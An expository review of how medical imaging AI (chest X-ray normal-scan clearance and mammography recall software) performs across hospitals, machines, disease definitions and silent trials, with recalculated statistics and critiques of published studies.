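One way to tell whether a model has done worse or the test is harder is to give radiologists the same images. In *CheXternal*, Rajpurkar, Joshi and colleagues (2021) did this with eight models that other groups had trained on CheXpert and entered in a public competition. They measured performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect answers and 0 for random ones. Unlike the AUC, the MCC requires a threshold. On CheXpert images, the models and radiologists had scored almost the same, at 0.570 and 0.568. On 420 NIH images, the models averaged 0.578 and the radiologists 0.537.

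For an enlarged heart, the models' MCC fell from 0.643 at Stanford to 0.517 at the NIH. The radiologists' MCC also fell, from 0.566 to 0.492, so at least part of the models' drop came from the images or the labels rather than a failure to transfer.

Rajpurkar and colleagues also changed only the image format, by having a physician photograph the Stanford X-rays on a computer screen with a phone. The patients, diseases and reference standard stayed the same. All eight models got worse, by an average of 0.036 MCC, and three did significantly worse than radiologists who had read the original images. The models did worst at detecting fluid around the lung, where seven of the eight did worse than the radiologists.

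These results are much more encouraging than those of 2018, and the researchers suggest larger and better public datasets are the reason. But the results come from competition entries tested on five common findings, using NIH images that the researchers had selected to include plenty of each disease.

The newest of these tests shows how a network can rank images well and still classify them badly. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two networks of different designs on NIH images and tested them at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. For the first network, the average AUC fell from 0.857 to 0.824 at Stanford and rose from 0.829 to 0.893 in Hanoi (on different sets of findings). The thresholds they had tuned at the NIH transferred far worse. At Stanford, sensitivity for fluid in the lungs (oedema)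 fell from 42% to under 1%, or about one case in 121, although the AUC for that finding was still 0.83. The second network, a more recent design, detected no cases of oedema there. Sensitivity for some other findings rose.

The researchers had tuned these thresholds to balance missed findings against false alarms, which is why sensitivity was low even at the original site. A threshold for clearing cases as normal would be more cautious, and sensitivity might not collapse as completely. But if software calls a case normal whenever no detector responds, a detector that has stopped responding lets abnormal cases through just as a missing one would.

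### A software upgrade on the mammography machine

The experiment that best isolates a change of machine was unplanned. In *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance*, De Vries, Colosimo and colleagues (2023) ran Mia, a commercial breast screening product, on 55,916 past examinations from one Scottish region. Mia scores each examination and recommends recalling the woman for further tests if the score reaches a threshold. Examinations that score below the threshold correspond to cleared scans.

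At the vendor's preset threshold, Mia recalled 47.7% of the women, whereas the screening service had recalled 5.0%. Mia's AUC was 0.95, so its ranking of the women had transferred even though the threshold had not. Mia's developers had worked with images from several manufacturers' machines, including an older Hologic model, but nobody had evaluated Mia on the Hologic model that the Scottish service used.

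The vendor then chose a new threshold from 16,204 local examinations, which revealed a second problem. On each of four machines, Mia's recall rate had jumped when the machine's software was upgraded, according to the image files. Mia recalled between 8% and 13% of women a month before the upgrade and between 24% and 39% afterwards, though Mia itself had not changed. The machines were upgraded at different times, so a change in the patients is an unlikely explanation. The human readers' recall rate and accuracy stayed about the same.

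The vendor ended up with two thresholds, 0.27 for images from the old software and 0.43 for images from the new software. A fifth machine never received the upgrade during the study, so a single threshold for the whole service would have been wrong for some of the women.

Here the upgrade raised scores, which creates unnecessary work but is safe. It would be dangerous for a service to set its threshold at 0.43 on upgraded machines and then apply it to a machine with the old software.

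On the examinations that the vendor had not used for calibration, new thresholds cut Mia's recall rate from 48.3% to 13.0% but raised the number of cancers below the threshold from 5 to 26 out of 303. The NPV barely changed, from 99.98% to 99.93%, because so few women have cancer. De Vries and colleagues, who studied only one product at one centre, add that many centres would struggle to collect enough data to recalibrate on their own.

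Google's mammography software shows a similar pattern. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports a recall rate of 10.9% on the Hologic model that Scotland used and 6.3% on its predecessor. This evidence is weaker because the two machines screened different women and the newer one accounted for only 4,692 examinations. When the software later ran on live cases in London, the researchers had to reset its threshold within weeks, although its AUC was still 0.98.

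Such differences between machines are common. Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues (2026), in *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings*, collected the settings of 498 British mammography machines over about a year. The audit covered seven models, each with two to seven software versions and at least three variants of image processing. Some Siemens machines used 80% of the standard radiation dose and others up to 150%. The five screening centres with Fujifilm machines had five different configurations. The audit did not measure how any AI product responded to these differences, so it shows how often a shift might occur but not how much harm it would do.

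### Diseases the training data lacked

A new disease is a harder test than a new machine, because changing the threshold may not help. A model trained on a normal class might still work, because it only has to detect that the lungs aren't normal and doesn't need to have learned what tuberculosis looks like.

Nabulsi, Sellergren and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning for Distinguishing Normal versus Abnormal Chest Radiographs*, built such a model at Google from 250,066 X-rays taken in five Indian cities. They removed all known tuberculosis cases, and the images predated COVID-19. They tested the model on patients who had had laboratory tests for tuberculosis or COVID-19, and used the results as the patients' true status. The columns for clearance, sensitivity and NPV use thresholds meant to give 95% sensitivity.

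| Test set | Share with the disease | AUC | Cleared | Sensitivity | NPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuberculosis, Shenzhen | 52% | 0.95 | 43% | 90% | 88% |
| Tuberculosis, Maryland | 40% | 0.97 | 38% | 98% | 98% |
| COVID-19, first Chicago hospital | 32% | 0.68 | 6% | 97% | 85% |
| COVID-19, second Chicago hospital | 48% | 0.65 | 10% | 91% | 56% |

The general notion of "abnormal" worked for tuberculosis. Single radiologists who read the Shenzhen images caught fewer cases than the model, only 70%, though they also raised fewer false alarms. Tuberculosis was new to the model but may have been an easy test, since it often produces opacities and fluid that the model had seen with other diseases.

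The model was almost useless for ruling out COVID-19. At the second Chicago hospital, its NPV was 56%, while clearing patients at random would have given 52%. But the reference standard was a virus test, and many infected people have normal X-rays. Many of the patients without COVID-19 also had other lung problems, so the model was right to call their scans abnormal. The radiologists' NPV at the same hospital was only 62%. The result is weaker evidence about whether "abnormal" transfers than about whether a normal X-ray rules out the suspected illness.

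The sensitivities in the table also depended on already having cases of the disease. Nabulsi and colleagues chose a separate threshold for each disease from 200 images with known test results, which no hospital has when a new disease first appears. The Shenzhen sample contained only 95 tuberculosis cases, so the threshold depended on the scores of about five of them. On the remaining Shenzhen patients, that threshold gave a sensitivity of 90%, below the target even at the hospital that had supplied the sample.

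*CheXseen* (Shi, Malhi and colleagues, 2021) tested whether "abnormal" covers unlabelled diseases, both when the training set includes images of them and when it doesn't. It compared two networks given labels for only "no disease" and three diseases. The first trained on all the CheXpert images, including those showing six other diseases, such as fractures and collapsed lungs. The second trained without the images showing those six.

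The first network distinguished disease from no disease as well as a control that had all the labels. The second did slightly worse overall, and its AUC was 0.028 below the first network's on images that showed only the six missing diseases. When a missing disease occurred together with a familiar one, the gap was 0.004. So labelling a disease matters little, as long as the training data include examples of it and those examples are not among the normal scans. The risk arises when a disease is absent from the training data and appears on its own. Shi and colleagues warn that models tend to call such scans "no disease".

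The network still held some information about the six missing diseases. The researchers trained a simple classifier on the values from its second-to-last layer, using 200 labelled studies, and it detected any of the six with an AUC of about 0.87. This could help a hospital that knows which diseases its software lacks and has examples of them, but it isn't a way to flag unknown diseases.

### Heatmaps as a warning sign

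Errors at a new hospital may be hard to prevent, but the software might still help readers detect them. Vendors often show a saliency map, a heatmap of the image regions that contributed to the output, expecting readers to notice when the software has relied on the wrong region. To test this theory, Chapagai and colleagues measured how strongly the heatmap for each decision was concentrated on the chest and checked whether this measure distinguished correct decisions from incorrect ones.

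When the first network reported a finding, the heatmap measure mostly failed to separate correct reports from false alarms. Its AUC was 0.48 at the NIH, 0.49 at Stanford and 0.62 in Hanoi (0.5 is chance). The distance between the network's score and the threshold did better at all three, with AUCs of 0.65, 0.61 and 0.69. Adding the heatmap measure to an error detector based on the model's confidence never raised the detector's AUC by more than 0.011. The researchers attribute this to confident false alarms coming from strong evidence inside the chest, just as correct reports do.

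In Hanoi, the heatmap measure made the error detector worse. At the NIH, reports with more concentrated heat had been wrong slightly more often, and the detector had learned to treat concentrated heat as a sign of error. In Hanoi, such reports were wrong less often.

When software clears scans, the errors that matter are missed findings, and a score's distance from the threshold was more useful for detecting these. Missed findings tended to score closer to the threshold than findings that were truly absent, and distance separated the two with AUCs between 0.70 and 0.84. A hospital that can re-read only some of its cleared scans would probably catch more misses by starting with those that scored just under the threshold. It would still need a random sample to estimate its miss rate, and starting near the threshold would not help find a disease that the software scores like a healthy chest.

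## Retrospective tests across hospitals

Companies and hospitals usually test a finished product retrospectively. They run it on stored scans that radiologists have already reported and compare its output with a panel's verdict. This puts no patient at risk, and one study can include many hospitals.

### Nine sites in England

*Robustness of an Artificial Intelligence Solution for Diagnosis of Normal Chest X-Rays* (Dyer, Smith and colleagues, 2022) gives an unusually detailed breakdown by hospital. The researchers were all affiliated with Behold.ai, the London company that makes red dot, the product they tested. They collected 4,060 chest X-rays, one per patient, taken at nine NHS sites on machines from nine named manufacturers. Two radiologists read each X-ray independently, and a third settled any disagreement.

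The software cleared 751 scans (18.5%), of which the panel judged 723 normal and 28 abnormal. This gives an NPV of 96.3%, although the paper reports 96.0%. Sensitivity was about 99%, and the software cleared 40% of the normal scans. In the table below, the counts of cleared scans and the share of normal scans cleared are calculated from the published percentages.

| Site | Scans | Normal | Cleared | Share of normal scans cleared | Abnormal scans cleared | NPV (95% interval) |
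|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, South-west | 1,027 | 36% | 14.7% (151) | 38% | 9 | 94.0% (88.6–96.8) |
| 2, South-east | 937 | 37% | 20.9% (196) | 52% | 13 | 93.4% (89.5–96.5) |
| 3, East | 476 | 57% | 25.4% (121) | 45% | 0 | 100% |
| 4, South-east | 399 | 15% | 3.5% (14) | 23% | 0 | 100% |
| 5, London | 317 | 75% | 30.6% (97) | 39% | 3 | 96.9% (92.0–99.1) |
| 6, Midlands | 288 | 66% | 25.3% (73) | 38% | 1 | 98.6% (93.8–100) |
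| 7, North-west | 252 | 69% | 22.6% (57) | 32% | 2 | 96.5% (87.9–100) |
| 8, South | 248 | 40% | 12.5% (31) | 31% | 0 | 100% |
| 9, South-east | 102 | 42% | 3.9% (4) | 9% | 0 | 100% |

Dyer and colleagues found no significant difference in NPV between sites and concluded that the software "would perform well in any NHS institution", which is a stronger claim than their data support.

The paper tests for significance by comparing 95% intervals, but gives none for the four sites without a miss. For site 3, an exact interval runs from 97.0% to 100%, entirely above the intervals for sites 1 and 2, so the difference is significant by the paper's own test. It may still be due to chance, since nine sites allow 36 pairwise comparisons. A single chi-squared test across all nine gives a p-value of about 0.07, which is only suggestive evidence of a difference.

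Equal NPVs would be surprising at sites with such different proportions of normal scans. If sensitivity and specificity were the same everywhere, the NPV would be about 85% at site 4 and 99% at site 5. The software cleared only 14 scans at site 4, too few for the study to reliably detect even a gap that large.

Site 9 is the extreme case. The software cleared four scans there, all normal, so the 100% in the table is almost no evidence of safety. Even with a true miss rate of 53%, all four scans would be normal one time in 20. This is an exact calculation, because the 3/n bound is too crude for so few scans.

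Dyer and colleagues suggest that the low clearance rate at site 9 may be due to the small sample, but 43 of the 102 scans there were normal, and at the overall rate the software should have cleared about 17 of them. Chance alone would produce four or fewer clearances about once in 100,000 times. Site 9 also had the lowest AUC of the nine sites, at 0.83, and its interval (0.73 to 0.90) does not overlap with that of site 2 (0.93 to 0.96). Something about the patients, the machines or the labels at site 9 probably differed, but the study does not identify what. The failure was in the safe direction, since the scans that the software did not clear went to radiologists.

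The results by manufacturer have the same weakness. Clearance ranged from 9.7% on Kodak machines to 26% on Carestream machines. The lowest NPV, 92.1% for Philips, comes from 38 cleared scans and has an interval from 77% to 98%. The paper also analyses manufacturers and hospitals separately, so if one hospital supplied most of one manufacturer's scans, the same difference would appear in both analyses and readers couldn't tell whether the machine or the hospital caused it.

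Age made a much larger difference than either. The software cleared 51% of scans from patients aged 18 to 30 but only 0.2% (1 of 591) from those aged 80 to 90. Dyer and colleagues point out that normal scans also become rarer with age, but this explains only part of the drop, because the share of normal scans fell only about sixfold, from 79% to 13%. Among scans the panel called normal, the software cleared 139 of 220 in the youngest group and 1 of 75 in the 80 to 90 group.

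A likely reason is that the radiologists knew each patient's age and could allow for it, whereas the software had only the image. Its learned notion of "normal" transfers poorly to older chests. A hospital with mostly elderly patients would save very little reading, whatever the reported overall clearance rate. Older patients might also explain part of the shortfall at site 9, but the paper does not give ages by site.

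### Consecutive patients in Denmark

Dyer and colleagues picked scans to balance patient groups, so the proportions of normal scans in their study are a poor guide to those in routine hospital practice. Two Danish studies avoided this problem by including consecutive patients.

Plesner, Müller and colleagues, in *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (2023), tested a commercial product on 1,529 adults who had chest X-rays in January 2020 at four hospitals in the capital region. Diagnostic Imaging's *Autonomous AI Shows Nearly 27 Percent Higher Sensitivity than Radiology Reports* identifies the product as Oxipit's ChestLink. The software flagged 1,090 of the 1,100 abnormal scans, a sensitivity of 99.1%, and cleared 120 of the 429 normal ones, or 28%. Clearing those 120 would have taken only about 8% of all scans off the radiologists' list.

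HealthITAnalytics' *AI Could Safely Automate Some X-ray Interpretation* reports that the software correctly cleared 11.6% of outpatient scans and 6.2% of scans from other settings. The four hospitals had different proportions of outpatients, but the share of normal scans cleared did not differ significantly between them, and sensitivity was above 96% at each. These results are better evidence of transfer than the English NPVs, because the share of normal scans cleared does not depend directly on prevalence, but they cover only four hospitals in one region.

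*Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting* (2024), by the same group (Plesner, Müller and colleagues), examined how much work a hospital could save at a given level of safety. It tested a different commercial product on radiographs from 1,961 adults at four Danish hospitals. According to RSNA's *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-rays* (2024), the vendor scaled the scores of 85 detectors and used the highest as the overall abnormality score. "Normal" therefore meant that no detector had a high scaled score, much as in the Dutch study that used the Lunit detector in reverse. The clearance rates and numbers of missed scans below are calculated from the published sensitivities and specificities.

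| Sensitivity | Specificity | Normal scans cleared (of 730) | Abnormal scans cleared (of 1,231) | Clearance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 24.5% | 179 | about 1 | 9% |
| 99.0% | 47.1% | 344 | about 12 | 18% |
| 98.0% | 52.7% | 385 | about 25 | 21% |

Lowering the sensitivity from 99.9% to 99.0% clears 165 more normal scans but adds about 11 misses. Lowering it further to 98.0% clears only 41 more and adds about 12 more misses, which looks like a much worse trade-off.

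Plesner and colleagues also checked whether the software's errors were as serious as those of radiologists. They set the threshold so that the software matched the 87.2% sensitivity of the hospitals' original reports, which meant that each missed 158 abnormal scans. A radiologist then graded the errors without knowing which came from the software and which from the reports. The software had 27 critical misses and the reports had 14. A miss was critical if, for example, the radiologist would have phoned the referring doctor about it at once.

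Plesner's explanation, quoted by RSNA, is that radiologists interpret findings in light of the patient's situation and the software does not. A hospital that only requires the software to match its radiologists' sensitivity would therefore get more critical misses. In this study, the software needed a sensitivity of at least 95.4% to have no more critical misses than the reports.

### A high AUC without a safe threshold

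A product can rank scans about as well as its competitors and still be unsuitable for clearing them as normal. *External Validation of an Artificial Intelligence Triaging System for Chest X-Rays* (Castilla, D'Amorim and colleagues, 2025) tested TRIA, a Brazilian product, at a university hospital in São Paulo that had supplied none of its training images. TRIA's maker, NeuralMed, funded the study. The researchers selected 568 X-rays with normal reports and 477 with abnormal ones, and compared four rules for combining TRIA's detectors into a single verdict.

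The best AUC was 0.927, about the same as the 0.92 in both the English and the Dutch studies. But the commercial product's rule had a specificity of 68.5% and a sensitivity of 92.2%, so it classified about 37 of the 477 abnormal scans as normal. The most cautious of the four rules reached a sensitivity of 94.3%, still far below the Danish results.

This isn't necessarily a flaw, since TRIA is only meant to move urgent scans up the reading queue. But if a hospital used the same output to clear scans, it would get little warning from the NPV. The NPV was 91.3% in this sample. Castilla and colleagues mention that new client sites typically have about one abnormal scan for every five normal ones, and at that ratio the same sensitivity and specificity would give an NPV of about 98%.

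### What each study called normal

So far this comparison has treated "normal" as if it meant the same thing in every study, and it did not.

A recalculation of the Dutch results from Schalekamp and colleagues shows that the definition changes sensitivity and specificity as well as the NPV. At their cautious threshold, the software cleared 314 of the 1,670 scans. Of these, 254 had no abnormality, 45 had clinically irrelevant findings, 11 had relevant but non-urgent findings and 4 had urgent ones.

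| What counts as normal | Normal scans in the sample | Abnormal scans among the 314 cleared | Sensitivity | Specificity | NPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No finding at all | 479 (29%) | 60 | 95.0% | 53% | 81% |
| Clinically irrelevant findings allowed | 811 (49%) | 15 | 98.3% | 37% | 95% |
| Everything allowed except urgent and critical findings | 1,150 (69%) | 4 | 99.2% | 27% | 99% |

(Schalekamp and colleagues give 94% and 98% for the last two NPVs because they leave the tolerated findings out of the calculation instead of counting them as normal.)

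The software, the threshold and the 314 cleared scans are the same in every row. A reader who saw only the top row would think the product misses too much but saves a good deal of work, and would think the opposite from the bottom row alone. The choice of which findings count as errors matters even more at the vendor's default threshold, where the software cleared 753 scans. Its NPV there was 59% if every finding counted as an error and 96% if only urgent and critical ones did.

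The rule for settling disagreements between radiologists can matter as much as the written definition of "normal". In *Using Artificial Intelligence to Stratify Normal versus Abnormal Chest X-rays*, Blake, Das and colleagues (2023), most of whom worked for Qure.ai, tested the company's qXR software on 993 scans from one NHS trust in East Kent. They counted a scan as normal only if both radiologists called it normal. This gave 390 normal scans and 603 abnormal ones, including all 167 on which the radiologists disagreed. The software flagged 601 of the 603 abnormal scans and classified 263 of the 390 normal scans as normal, for a sensitivity of 99.7% and a specificity of 67.4%.

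That specificity is the highest of any study so far that reached 99% sensitivity, but counting disputed scans as abnormal raised it. This removed the doubtful scans from the normal group and left the ones that two radiologists found easy. The software missed only two abnormal scans, so it must have flagged at least 165 of the 167 disputed ones. If Blake and colleagues had counted disputed scans as normal, those flags would have been false alarms, and the specificity would have been about 47%.

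The results were fairly stable within East Kent. Specificity was 61% for inpatients, 65% in the emergency department, 68% for patients referred by general practitioners and 73% for outpatients, and sensitivity was above 99% in all four groups. However, the inpatient figure is based on 55 normal scans, and all the groups came from one trust.

*Accuracy of an artificial intelligence-enabled diagnostic assistance device* (Kumar, Patel and colleagues, 2024) evaluated an earlier version of qXR on 522 scans from six hospitals in the Frimley trust. It used a much looser definition of normal, under which a scan was normal if the patient needed no further imaging or follow-up. All the patients came from general practitioners or outpatient clinics, and 88% of their scans were normal. Under the stricter definition used in East Kent, 49% of scans from the same two sources were normal, although the patients'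 average ages were similar. Part of the gap may exist because Blake and colleagues planned for roughly equal numbers of normal and abnormal scans in East Kent. But more chests will also count as normal under a definition that ignores old fractures and long-standing nodules.

The software cleared two-thirds of the Frimley scans and about a third of the comparable scans in East Kent. These clearance rates alone do not show that it works twice as well in Frimley.

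Two studies of patients outside hospital wards used definitions between these extremes. *Using artificial intelligence to detect chest X-rays with no significant findings* (2022) covered 9,579 primary care X-rays from Oulu in Finland. The software missed nine abnormal scans. Four showed a slightly enlarged heart, four showed slightly increased opacity in the lungs and one showed a little fluid around the lung. In *Large-Scale Study on AI’s Impact on Identifying Chest Radiographs* (2024), Mansoor, Schmuecking and colleagues tested research software on 14,057 American outpatients. They looked for scans with "no actionable disease", meaning scans that were completely normal or showed certain well-defined findings that required no action. The software's misses made up 0.3% of all scans, or about 1.5% of the scans it cleared.

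The table lists each study's definition. The percentages in the last column use that definition, and some are calculated from the study's published figures.

| Study | What counted as normal | Normal scans | Clearance rate | Specificity | Abnormal share of cleared scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plesner and colleagues, 2023 | No finding, not even chronic changes or anatomical variants | 28% | 8.5% | 28% | 7.7% |
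| Schalekamp and colleagues | No finding | 29% | 19% | 53% | 19% |
| Dyer and colleagues | No finding, no medical device except ECG leads, and a technically good image | 44% | 18.5% | 40% | 3.7% |
| Blake and colleagues | Both radiologists call it normal | 39% | 27% | 67% | 0.8% |
| Plesner and colleagues, 2024, at 99.0% sensitivity | "Unremarkable": no finding, or only minor ones from a set list | 37% | 18% | 47% | 3.4% |
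| *Using artificial intelligence to detect chest X-rays with no significant findings* | No significant finding | 48% | 18% | 36% | 0.5% |
| Mansoor and colleagues | No actionable disease | 71% | 21% | 29% | 1.5% |
| Kumar and colleagues | No further imaging or follow-up needed | 88% | 67% | 76% | 0.6% |

The last column, which ranges from 0.5% to 19%, is not a sound basis for ranking the products, because its figures depend on what counts as abnormal. Of the ten scans that ChestLink wrongly cleared in Denmark, nine had only findings that the radiologists considered unnecessary to report, such as an extra rib at the base of the neck or slight wear in the spine, according to RSNA's *AI Accurately Identifies Normal and Abnormal Chest X-rays* (2023). Under the looser definition that the same group used a year later, these nine would presumably have counted as correct, and the abnormal share of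 cleared scans would have dropped from 7.7% to 0.8%. The tenth scan was of a 44-year-old man with a faint pneumonia, which the original radiology report had also missed and a CT scan showed five hours later.

Nash and colleagues propose that the profession or a regulator agree on a definition before hospitals use such software autonomously. Products would also be easier to compare if every study listed its cleared scans by severity, as Schalekamp and colleagues did, because readers could then apply their own definition.

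### How often radiologists agree

Radiologists can disagree about whether a scan is normal even when they have a precise written definition. The definition in the English study covered the depth of the patient's breath and the visibility of the vertebrae behind the heart. The first two readers agreed on whether a scan was normal or abnormal in 82.0% of cases, and on the complete list of findings in only 54.1%. In East Kent, two senior radiologists agreed on normal versus abnormal in 83.2% of cases.

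The radiologists disagreed on about 730 (18%) of the 4,060 English scans, while the software missed 28 abnormal ones. In all 28, one of the first two radiologists had called the scan normal and the third had overruled that reading. If the third radiologist had instead agreed that these scans were normal, the software would have had a perfect NPV. Differences of a few percentage points between hospitals could therefore come from the radiologists who set the reference standard.

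Dyer and colleagues find it reassuring that the software missed nothing that both readers had seen. This does suggest that none of the errors was glaring, but a subtle finding can still be serious. The misses included a curved spine and a 2 mm nodule, and only follow-up could show whether the nodule mattered.

Their comparison with radiologists is less convincing. The radiologists' reported NPV was 89.1%, well below the software's. But the radiologists had to give a verdict on every scan, including the doubtful ones, while the software only had to pick out the 18.5% it scored as most clearly normal. A fairer test would compare the software's NPV with the radiologists' NPV on the scans they were most confident in calling normal.

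The Danish comparison from 2023 has a related problem. The hospitals' original reports identified 72.3% of abnormal scans and the software identified 99.1%, but 190 of the 299 abnormalities missing from the reports were of a kind these hospitals don't routinely report. The researchers told Diagnostic Imaging that comparing the two accuracies is "not meaningful", because the software works at a threshold that no radiologist would use in practice.

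### What stored scans cannot show

How researchers select stored scans determines which difficulties the software will face. Schalekamp and colleagues excluded 297 X-rays taken at the bedside, and Blake and colleagues excluded 47 of poor quality. Castilla and colleagues found their abnormal scans by searching reports for words such as "pneumonia" and "nodule", so their sample could include an unlisted disease only when it appeared alongside a listed one. Dyer and colleagues kept poor-quality images, which made up 14% of their sample. They also kept 608 X-rays taken from front to back, the usual method for patients who cannot stand, and the software cleared only 22 of these.

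A study's method of checking scans can also hide errors. According to Schalekamp and colleagues, experts in the Oulu study reviewed only the scans on which the software and the original report disagreed. If a radiologist had missed a tumour and the software also cleared the scan, the result counted as a success. The sensitivity of 99.8% is therefore probably too high, by an unknown amount.

The software missed two abnormal scans in Frimley. One patient had a normal CT scan afterwards, but the other had a faint shadow that proved to be cancer. A newer version of qXR detected the cancer when Kumar and colleagues ran it on the same image. The published accuracy is for the older version, which hospitals may no longer be able to buy.

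Several of the thresholds would also be untested at a new hospital. Schalekamp and colleagues set their cautious threshold on the same scans they used to measure its performance, and the 2024 Danish study likewise reports its three sensitivities for the same patients it used to derive them. Kumar and colleagues calculate that a threshold of 0.15 instead of 0.5 would have eliminated both misses in Frimley but lowered specificity from 76% to 52%. Because the sample had only 64 abnormal scans, that threshold might well miss some abnormal scans in another sample of the same size.

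Most of these collections also cover a short period. The Dutch scans came from two weeks in October 2016, and those in the later Danish study came from 12 days in January 2020. Periods this short would almost certainly miss a software upgrade like the one that disrupted breast screening in Scotland. Studies of stored scans also cannot measure whether a doctor would question an automatic normal report when the patient's symptoms suggest otherwise, because the patients had already received their reports.

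## Silent trials and live use in hospitals

In a silent trial, also called shadow mode, the software scores scans as they arrive, but its output does not affect anyone's care. Unlike a study of selected stored scans, it includes whatever patients, poor images and machine upgrades come along while it runs. Radiologists still report every scan, so researchers can compare the software's scores with the reports.

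### A year at five NHS sites

In *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs*, Storey, Chung and colleagues (2026) ran a commercial product, Annalise CXR Enterprise, at five NHS hospital sites for 12 months. It processed 63,083 adult chest X-rays and classified 12,422 (20%) as normal. Compared with the radiologists' reports, it had a sensitivity of 97%, a specificity of 35% and a negative predictive value of 94%. These figures imply that the radiologists reported about 47% of the X-rays as abnormal.

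Both the software's result and the report were "normal" for 18.5% of all the X-rays. The software also cleared about 750 X-rays that had abnormal reports. Experts reviewed these disagreements and found 31 clinically significant misses, most involving subtle or overlapping lesions.

The software made 31 significant misses among the 12,422 scans it cleared, a rate of 0.25%, or one in 400 (95% interval 0.17% to 0.35%). Storey and colleagues give the rate as 0.05% because they divide by all 63,083 scans, including the four-fifths that the software labelled abnormal and so could not have wrongly cleared.

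A manager can use the 0.05% to estimate how many significant misses to expect from a year's X-rays, but a patient with a normal report needs the 0.25%. The lower figure is a poor measure of the software because it shrinks whenever the software clears fewer scans. A product that cleared only 1% of scans and got one in 20 of those seriously wrong would also score 0.05%. Neither figure gives the share of serious disease that the software misses, which requires dividing by the number of scans with a significant abnormality. If 5% of all scans had one, for example, the 31 misses would be about 1% of those scans.

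More than half of the 750 apparent errors were probably not the software's fault. The researchers used a language-processing program to label each report as normal or abnormal, and such a program can mislabel a report that, say, mentions pneumonia only to rule it out. The review found 412 labelling errors, which the researchers excluded. If all 412 were cleared scans with normal reports, the program mislabelled only about 3.4% of the normal reports in that group. Those errors still outnumbered the 340 or so real disagreements, and correcting them raises the NPV from 94% to about 97%.

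This correction can only make the software look better, because the experts reviewed only the scans on which the software and the labelling program disagreed. If the program had read an abnormal report as normal and the software had also cleared the scan, the experts would not have reviewed it. A hospital running its own silent trial could check for such errors by having someone read a random sample of the reports for scans on which the two agreed.

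These figures all pool the five sites, so they don't show whether the software worked equally well at each. Separate figures for each site would be most useful for the clearance rate and the specificity, which are based on thousands of scans. They would be much less useful for significant misses, because there were so few. If each site cleared the same number of scans, we would expect about six such misses per site in the year, and chance alone could easily produce anything from two to 12.

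### Software that hospitals already use

*Real-World Performance of Autonomously Reporting Normal Chest Radiographs in NHS Trusts* (Smith, Naunton Morgan and colleagues, 2023) describes live use of red dot, the product that Dyer and colleagues tested at nine English sites. The software automatically generated normal reports for chest X-rays that general practitioners had requested. It had been running at a trust in Somerset since December 2022 and at one in Calderdale and Huddersfield since March 2023. All five authors worked for red dot's maker, Behold.ai, or held stock or options in the company.

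The study covers 4,654 X-rays from six weeks in April and May 2023. The software cleared 930 of them (20%), and radiologists judged 36 of those abnormal (3.9%). They considered none clinically significant. Ten showed long-standing bone changes or variants, such as old rib fractures, and nine were poor-quality images, some with part of the lung cut off. After feedback from the trusts, the researchers tried a looser definition of normal, which reduced the errors from 36 to 22.

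A radiologist read every cleared scan, on average less than four hours after the hospital sent it, so the software was running under supervision, although Smith and colleagues call the reporting autonomous. One radiologist did 84% of this checking. Because the audit included only cleared scans, the checkers presumably knew the software's conclusion, which could make a faint abnormality easier to overlook.

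The two trusts had similar error rates, 4.0% in Somerset and 3.8% in Calderdale and Huddersfield, despite using largely different machines. Smith and colleagues take this as evidence that the software generalises across populations and equipment, but two features of the study weaken that evidence. The training data included other X-rays from both trusts, so neither was really new to the software. The company also set a separate threshold for each trust using about 1,000 local X-rays. The clearance rates differed in live use, and the company later adjusted the thresholds so that both trusts cleared exactly 20%. The result supports the claim that a ranking can work at two sites with a separate threshold for each, but not that one threshold would have worked at both.

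Red dot had no significant misses in a sample of 930, but this also does not show that it is safer than the product in the silent trial. By the 3/n rule, its true rate of significant misses could be as high as 0.32%. If the rate were 0.25%, as in the silent trial, a sample of this size would contain no significant misses about one time in ten.

A much larger audit at University Hospital Birmingham tested Oxipit's ChestLink on past X-rays. According to AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting*, it covered 82,761 reports, which a language-processing tool had sorted into normal and abnormal. ChestLink cleared 9,821 scans, about 12% of the total. In 426 cases it cleared a scan that clinicians had reported as abnormal, and 15 of these were clinically significant. (The account leaves it unclear whether the 426 are part of the 9,821 or additional to them,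 but the significant-miss rate is about 0.15% of cleared scans either way.)

The table compares the three studies, with intervals calculated from the published counts.

| Study | Scans cleared | Cleared scans called abnormal by a radiologist or report | Significant misses | As a share of all scans | As a share of cleared scans (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storey and colleagues | 12,422 of 63,083 | about 750, including labelling errors | 31 | 0.05% | 0.25% (0.17–0.35%) |
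| Smith and colleagues | 930 of 4,654 | 36 | 0 | 0% | 0% (0–0.40%) |
| Birmingham audit | 9,821 of 82,761 | 426 | 15 | 0.02% | 0.15% (0.09–0.25%) |

When errors are counted as a share of all scans, ChestLink looks nearly three times as safe as the Annalise product, partly because it cleared a smaller share of them. When errors are counted as a share of cleared scans, the rates are closer and their intervals overlap. The studies may also have defined "clinically significant" differently.

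Aditya Kale, who led the Birmingham audit, seems to mix up denominators in an interview on Oxipit's website. He discusses a larger set of 140,000 X-rays, of which ChestLink cleared just under 15,000. He describes a 4% disagreement rate "from the 140,000 scans", which fell to 1% after a consultant reviewed the cases. But 4% of 140,000 is 5,600, which would make more than a third of the cleared scans wrong. The percentages almost certainly refer to cleared scans, so 1% is about 150. Kale also describes the 1% as the share of abnormal cases that ChestLink missed, but the set contained about 77,000 abnormal scans, and 150 misses would be only 0.2% of them.

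There is less evidence from outside Britain. *Real-World evaluation of an AI triaging system for chest X-rays* (Sridharan, Seah Xin Hui and colleagues, 2024) describes a prospective study at Changi General Hospital in Singapore. AuntMinnie's *AI performs well triaging lung x-rays in real-world settings* reports that the software, Lunit's CXR Triage, had a specificity of 99% for urgent cases and could cut turnaround times by 77%. The software therefore rarely marked a non-urgent scan as urgent, which is useful for ordering a reading queue, but specificity does not measure how often it would clear an abnormal scan.

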